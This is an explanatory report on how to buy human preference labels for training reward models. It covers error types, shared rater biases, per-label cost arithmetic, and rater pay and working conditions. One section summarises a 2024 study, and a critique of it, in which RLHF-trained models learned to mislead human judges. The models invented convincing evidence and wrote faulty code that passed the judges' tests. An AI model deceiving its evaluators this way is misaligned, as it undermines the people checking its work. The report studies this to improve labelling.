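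Errors on close pairs seem to do the most harm. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the answer that the smaller reward model scored higher changed in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped labels were those with the largest gaps. This probably exaggerates the effect of honest uncertainty, because Wu reversed all the labels on the closest pairs, while a rater who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time.

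Raters may hardly have a preference on such pairs, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between two replies and then justify the choice on a new page, which sometimes showed the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The new page did not show the replies side by side, and people reasonably trust a website to record their clicks correctly, so the result is better evidence that written reasons are unreliable than that the original choices were careless.

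### Shared error

More labels will not help when raters make the same mistake. For example, careful judges might prefer the shorter of two answers in 55% of comparisons. A pool of raters that flips 25% of its labels at random would still choose the shorter answer 52.5% of the time. A second pool makes no random errors but favors longer answers. In seven of every 100 comparisons, its raters pick the longer answer when the shorter one is better, so they choose the shorter answer only 48% of the time.

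| Labels | Chance that most labels favour the shorter answer, 25% random errors | The same, 7% errors towards length | Fitted reward advantage of the shorter answer in the second pool (95% range; correct value 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 34% | −0.47 to 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 10% | −0.20 to 0.04 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | −0.12 to −0.04 |

The second pool makes less than a third as many mistakes as the first, but a reward model trained on its labels converges on the wrong answer as the data grows. The bias is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels, but by 10,000 the model has learned a fitted advantage close to −0.08 (ln(0.48/0.52)).

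The same arithmetic applies to raters who trust a confident tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both this tendency and length bias among the common sources of error in preference data. For length bias, it recommends controlling for answer length in evaluation. For fluent but wrong answers, it recommends fact-checking, expert labels and giving the system reference material to consult. A buyer can correct for length without knowing the subject, because a computer can count words, but finding a false claim in a confident answer takes someone who can check it.

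### Honest raters who could not check the answer

A shared error becomes more serious when the language model starts training against the reward model, since training favours whatever scores well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training would fool people too. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about passages several thousand words long. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice, and each judge had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

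| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the answers more correct. The judges reading passages used their full three minutes for both models, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the judges were not putting in less effort. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

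The size of these increases is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the question task, the model saw only the start of most passages and the reward model saw none of the text, so a convincing argument was often the only way to score well. The reviewers corrected one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim, but they did not repeat the tests with people. Wen's team defended the missing text as a way of imitating raters who have no time to check a long document.

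The rates before RLHF are more useful for a buyer of labels. Raters who had every reason to be accurate, and used all the time they had, still approved over 40% of the wrong answers about the passages. They were paying attention, so an attention check would not have caught them. Including the correct answers they rejected, they misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers before RLHF. Even if those mistakes were random, a label would hold only 2% to 3% of the information in a perfect one. The mistakes were probably not random, since every answer came with an argument in its favour.

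### Experiments with better labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project to build reward models from curated public data, compared several ways of improving labels. It started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully filtered dataset and added more comparisons. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new labels, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models filtered them alone. In a separate test, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

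*Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports what made the human labels useful. The same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions:

| What the raters had | Change in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that comparison, drafted by a language model | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

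The first gain may not be real, because reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling already differed by up to 0.6 points. The last gain is much larger. Raters following the full procedure had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. The raters' ability to check the responses therefore mattered far more than human review alone.

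These experiments covered only the first of eight rounds of labelling, and the benchmarks include many questions with definite answers, where tools should help most. The researchers also could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale in 2025. Language models have improved considerably since, so filtering by AI alone might now add more than 0.1 points.

In another controlled experiment, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, trained two versions of a model to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. One learned from a benchmark's original labels, which relied partly on GPT-4, and the other from labels that a newer model had recalculated using web searches and code. The second version was right 13.5 percentage points more often on 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves.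 The researchers had picked those cases from the ones where the two sets of labels disagreed most, which probably widened the gap. The experiment shows the value of accurate labels in a technical field, but because AI systems produced both sets, it doesn't show whether doctors would have supplied better labels than crowdworkers.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, and that in those cases only the highest-quality labels can improve them. This is plausible for factual questions but less so for tone, because users are the authority on which reply they find friendlier.

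*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows that labels from specialists can produce strong reward models. NVIDIA collected over 40,000 comparisons, using raters with relevant degrees, work experience or languages for the specialised tasks, and its reward models had leading scores on two benchmarks at the time. But the scores don't isolate the specialists' contribution, since the prompts, answers and underlying model also affect them.

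Testing whether experts' or a crowd's labels produce a better reward model would require training the same model twice on the same pairs of answers, once with each group's labels. No such comparison appears to be public. Jha's comparison of expert and crowd labels in MultiPref measured only how often they differed. The dataset would allow the experiment, since both groups judged every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models, but picked each pair's label at random from the experts' and the crowd's. After filtering and excluding ties, it had fewer than 6,000 labels for training, so a small advantage for either group would be hard to detect. The experiment would also need test answers that are independently verifiable, because testing on the experts' own labels would favour the model trained on them.

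### Knowledge or a broad sample

Without that experiment, buyers have to choose between experts and a wider group based on the kind of error each group is likely to share. In code, medicine and mathematics, lay raters will tend to miss the same mistakes and prefer the same fluent replies, so the buyer needs raters with relevant knowledge. Those raters also need time and tools. The students in Wen's study could program, but in ten minutes they still approved almost 30% of the faulty programs the model wrote before RLHF.

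When rating tone, everyday usefulness or contested values, a small group of experts could introduce a shared error of its own. If 20 doctors all like formal prose, the reward model will learn that preference just as it would learn a bias towards length. Coyne points out that raters who provide evidence of what a community thinks, like people answering a poll, need no special qualification as long as together they represent the community. In such cases he also recommends recording the share of raters who chose each answer instead of a majority verdict.

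Collecting varied opinions does not guarantee that the reward model will reflect them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed over which was better as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label. A developer who pays for a representative sample should therefore set aside some contested pairs and check that the model scores the two answers in each pair similarly.

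Many prompts need both kinds of rater. Coyne mainly recommends dividing the judgement into separate questions and choosing people for each. If a user asks about chest pain, doctors can judge whether the advice is safe, and a broad sample of adults can judge whether it is clear and kind. A doctor who answers only "which reply is better?" gives one label for both questions, so the reward model is trained on a label that could reflect either medical knowledge or a taste for formal prose, with no information to distinguish them.

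## Pay and the cost of a usable label

Doctors cost far more per hour than a broad sample of adults, so a buyer also has to work out whether doctors' labels are worth the extra cost. Advertised hourly rates are a poor guide because they leave out the supplier's cut and because raters often earn less than advertised.

### What the buyer pays on top of wages

Prolific is the easiest supplier to price because it publishes its fees. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of 42.857% on top of participants' pay for companies and a third for universities and non-profits. The fee also applies to bonuses, but representative samples cost nothing extra. Buyers must offer at least $8 (£6) an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12 (£9), so a company that follows the recommendation spends at least $17.14 per hour of work. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends higher pay for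 people with coding experience or advanced degrees, and offers individual quotes for datasets managed by Prolific's own staff.

Buyers set the pay on MTurk, and a typical task paid a few cents, according to TechRadar. Amazon's last fee, listed in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, was 20% of the reward, or 40% if ten or more workers did the same task. The minimum fee was one cent per assignment, or 50% of the reward on a two-cent task. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, MTurk's closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that buyers used for labelling and human review.

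Expert networks usually negotiate their prices privately. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60–70% of its gross revenue. At that share, an expert who earns $111 an hour costs the buyer between $159 and $185 an hour. Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. These figures imply a slightly higher share of about 73%.

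| Source | What the buyer pays when raters receive $70 |
|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing marketplace (MTurk, until 2026) | $84, or $98 with ten or more workers per task |
| Expert network (Mercor) | About $100–117, estimated from its total payouts |
| Recruited panel (Prolific) | $100 for a company, $93.33 for a university or non-profit |

Mercor's markup is thus not much higher than the one Prolific charges companies, and most of the price difference between an expert and an ordinary panel member is wages. But a buyer who runs a study on Prolific must also pay its own staff to write the instructions and check the work, while an expert network would do some of this for the buyer.

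### Advertised rates and reported earnings

Mercor has published different averages for hourly pay. In January 2026 its website gave an average of $86 (Fortune, 2026), while its listings ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. By September, according to Dagens PS, Mercor's page for experts gave an average of $111, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had told Fast Company that the average was around $125. Mercor's home page has since shown an "average contracted rate" of $90. The figures may cover different months or groups of contractors, so $111 is only a rough guide to what an expert earns.

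Advertised rates for doctors vary almost as much. A Mercor advertisement reposted as 24-MAG's *Physician Expert Network* offers $110–250 an hour. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, for doctors with at least two years of US practice, offers $130–180, and its *Healthcare & Clinical Experts*, for health workers more generally, offers $50–180. Twenty-three doctors who reported their pay from various companies on Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* had a median of $170. They are a small group of volunteers and their answers appear to be unverified, but they suggest that doctors do receive roughly the advertised rates.

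Most raters earn much less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average US pay for an "AI trainer" at $31 an hour in early 2026, based on rates and listings from job sites. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs* gave $40.50 in June for a job title that probably attracts more specialised workers. Both averages mix preference labelling with other work, so Mercor's breakdown by tier is more useful. General raters who rank chatbot answers are in the lowest tier, at $12–25 an hour. People who judge answers in a particular subject or language earn $25–53, and licensed professionals start at $75.

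Advertised pay also differs widely between companies. According to *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public listings, the best-paying platform in December 2026 typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the highest rate was $300 at Surge AI and the lowest was $24 at Volga Partners. These categories are broad, so the two companies may have been looking for very different people. Still, a buyer can infer little about pay from a vendor's statement that it uses "experts".

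*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports the lowest US figure, from a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity. Respondents reported earning a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for such time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average less than $12 an hour across paid and unpaid time.

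The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The respondents' jobs also ranged from rating search results to evaluating chatbots. However, the median of $15 is believable because it is within Mercor's own range for general raters.

Specialists can also earn less than the advertised rate. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend studying mathematics and philosophy who joined Outlier for an advertised $50 an hour. Half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, for which Outlier paid $25 an hour. If reviews took half his time, he averaged $37.50. He also did two hours of unpaid onboarding and earned nothing for questions the model answered too easily. This secondhand account of one worker doesn't show how common such a gap is.

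A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. About 30,000 professionals work on Mercor each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI. Split evenly among them, $4 million a day comes to around $930 each per week, or roughly ten hours of work at $90 an hour.

### From an hourly rate to the cost of a label

The cost of a label depends on how fast raters work, how much the buyer spends on checking and how many labels survive the checks:

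cost per usable label = (hourly cost ÷ labels per hour + cost of checks per label) ÷ share kept

Suppose a company pays general raters $15 an hour through Prolific, or $21.43 with the fee. At 12 comparisons an hour, each label costs $1.79. The company also pays an expert about $14 to recheck one label in ten, which adds $1.40 per label, and it discards 20% of the labels. A usable label then costs ($1.79 + $1.40) ÷ 0.8, or about $4, more than twice the initial $1.79. A platform that charges less per response can cost more per usable response if fewer of its responses are kept, as MTurk did compared with Prolific in Douglas's survey.

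A label can pass every check and still be wrong. If errors are random and occur at a rate ε, a label carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a perfect one. Dividing the cost of a usable label by this fraction gives the cost of a clean-label equivalent, which is the cost of getting as much information as one perfect label carries.

The example below compares general raters with experts. It assumes that both groups label 12 comparisons an hour, that the buyer keeps every label, and that checks and supplier fees add no cost. The wages are the survey's $15 median and Mercor's $111 average, but the error rates are invented.

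| Task and raters | Cost per label | Assumed error rate | Information per label | Cost per clean-label equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday task, general raters | $1.25 | 0.30 | 0.16 | $7.80 |
| Everyday task, experts | $9.25 | 0.10 | 0.64 | $14.50 |
| Specialist task, general raters | $1.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | $125 |
| Specialist task, experts | $9.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | $26 |

On the everyday task, an expert's label carries four times as much information as a general rater's but costs 7.4 times as much, so general raters are cheaper for the same amount of information. Experts would be cheaper only if they charged less than $60 an hour. On the specialist task, an expert's label carries 36 times as much information, so experts would be cheaper at any rate below $540 an hour. Adding Prolific's and Mercor's fees would raise all four costs by 43% to 67% without changing which group is cheaper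 for either task.

The specialist result depends heavily on the assumption that general raters are wrong 45% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If they were wrong 40% of the time, their cost would fall from $125 to $31, close to the experts' $26. The two groups would cost the same at an error rate of about 39%, and at 35% general raters would be cheaper, at about $14.

If raters make mistakes independently, a buyer can estimate their error rate from the kappa in a pilot where two raters from the same source judge each pair. The pilot has to be fairly large because agreement changes little with the error rate. Raters who are wrong 45% of the time agree on 50.5% of pairs, and raters who are wrong 35% of the time agree on 54.5%. That gap is twice the standard error at about 625 pairs. At $1.25 each, the 1,250 labels would cost around $1,560, which is little for a buyer about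 to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on experts.

The same arithmetic can show whether checks are worth their cost. If the Prolific raters in the earlier example were wrong 30% of the time, an unchecked label at $1.79 would cost about $11 per clean-label equivalent. Checked labels at $4 each would need an error rate of 20% or less to match that. Rechecking one label in ten might not reduce errors that much at first, but it could be worthwhile later if the buyer used the results to dismiss careless raters and then checked less often.

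### When raters share the same mistake

All these prices hold only if raters make their mistakes independently. If they do, a majority vote among about 270 general raters would be right on 95% of comparisons in the specialist task, for around $340 per comparison. Seven experts would reach 97% for about $65.

Now suppose that the general raters all judge the same 55 comparisons in 100 correctly and all prefer the more fluent wrong answer on the other 45. A majority vote is then right 55% of the time, whether the buyer collects three labels per comparison or 3,000, so the $125 in the table badly understates the problem.

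If the experts shared a taste for formal prose, they would be even worse value on the everyday task, because the buyer would be paying extra for consistently biased labels.

### What researchers have measured about pay

There is little direct evidence that better-paid raters are more careful, though it seems reasonable to expect. Prolific's advice to buyers cites a study of MTurk participants which concluded that fair pay and realistic completion times had a large effect on the quality of data they were "willing to provide". It is unclear from that phrase whether the researchers measured accuracy or asked workers about their attitudes. Prolific also has a financial interest in the conclusion, because it charges a percentage of what participants earn.

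Pay also has limits, since Wen's judges approved many wrong answers even though they earned more for correct judgements. Higher pay may persuade raters to read an answer twice, but it can't give them knowledge or documents they don't have.

Other research measures how platforms treat workers but doesn't test how this affects their labels. An Oxford assessment of 15 platforms, including MTurk and Scale AI, found that every platform was far from ensuring basic standards of fair work, according to TIME. It drew on a survey of 752 workers in 94 countries. Researchers at Utrecht University have linked unpredictable work on such platforms to anxiety and burnout, according to Bianet. Anxious or exhausted people probably make more mistakes, but nobody appears to have published an experiment in which raters judge the same pairs of chatbot answers for different pay or under different contracts.

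### Piece rates and time limits

A piece rate pays per task, so a rater who works faster earns more per hour. Anthropic paid its MTurk workers this way. Prolific in effect does the same, because it pays every participant in a study the same fixed amount however long they take.

Prolific's protection against low pay can fail when many participants rush. Prolific tells its members that it calculates a study's hourly rate from the median time participants took. Suppose a buyer pays $2 for a set of comparisons that takes 20 minutes to read properly, but most raters skim it in 10. The median rate is $12 an hour, which is what Prolific recommends, but the careful raters earn $6 an hour, which is below its minimum and gives them good reason to leave or start skimming too.

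Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but some clients restore it with time limits. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria worked through an unnamed talent broker on a contract for a leading AI lab. She says the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. In the union survey, more than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. These responses are perceptions, not measured error rates, although raters are well placed to know when they haven't had time to finish reading.

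A buyer who tightens the time limit could easily lose money. Suppose general raters at $15 an hour have five minutes per comparison and get 30% wrong. Cutting the limit to three minutes lowers the cost of a label by 40%, from $1.25 to $0.75. But if the error rate rises to 35%, the cost per clean-label equivalent rises from about $7.80 to $8.30. The buyer's invoices would show only the lower cost per label.

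### Unpaid tests and missing training

Raters often do unpaid work before they start earning. Mercor's salary guide tells applicants to expect two to three hours of onboarding and initial assessments on AI training sites. Three unpaid hours hardly matter to someone who then works for months, but on a ten-hour project at $50 an hour they reduce the effective hourly rate to about $38. Applicants with other work may decide this isn't worthwhile, and they could be the experts the buyer wants. Mercor's guide presents the tests more favourably, as a way to qualify for better-paid work.

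*The Problems with Proxies*, a 2024 study of people who commission data work, argues that buyers rely on improvised entry requirements and trial tasks to identify good workers, and that this can damage data quality. It also finds that buyers tend to mention workers only to blame them for bad data. The criticism of trial tasks fits OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT, but without any test, buyers would have no evidence that a rater understands the task, so paying for the trial seems a better remedy than dropping it.

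Raters who pass an entry test also need training on the job itself. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Even if disgruntled workers were overrepresented, the figure should worry buyers, because raters who misunderstand the instructions in the same way will make the same mistakes. Victoria describes constantly changing guidelines and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them.

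### Sudden loss of work

Many raters don't know whether their project will last another week. Katya, a writer identified by a pseudonym in 凤凰网's report, had worked through Mercor for two days when her project was paused, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. Afraid of losing this work too, she accepted and kept going until she could no longer stay awake. It is unclear from her account how accurate her ratings were, but few buyers would want their conversations judged by someone that tired.

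Victoria lost her work more gradually. The number of people on her project tripled, and others claimed new tasks within seconds. She went from 20 paid hours a week to a total of three in her last two weeks. Such conditions give raters an incentive to take any task that appears and find out later whether they can do it. Circe's friend lost his Outlier account without an explanation, so he couldn't learn from whatever mistake he had made.

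Marketplaces have had similar problems. Turkopticon, which campaigns for MTurk workers, collected 305 reports of suspended accounts in about two weeks during one wave of payment problems, according to Computer Weekly. News that Amazon would close MTurk emerged only about five weeks before the closing date, and many workers heard it from one another, according to Tech Policy Press. In its notice, Amazon attributed the decision to a regular assessment of its services.

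Mercor warns in its salary guide that there may be plenty of projects one month and far fewer the next, and suggests working on two or three platforms at once. This is sensible advice for raters, but it means that someone who has just learned a buyer's guidelines may switch to a competitor's the same day, and may have taken another job by the time the next batch is ready.

Courts may eventually force labeling companies to pay raters for waiting and training. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and the misclassification of employees as contractors, according to Bianet, and Surge AI faces similar claims. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and the claims against Surge are also unproven. If the companies have to pay for waiting and training, they will probably pass some of the cost on to buyers, and the price of a label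 will come closer to the full cost of the time raters spend on it.
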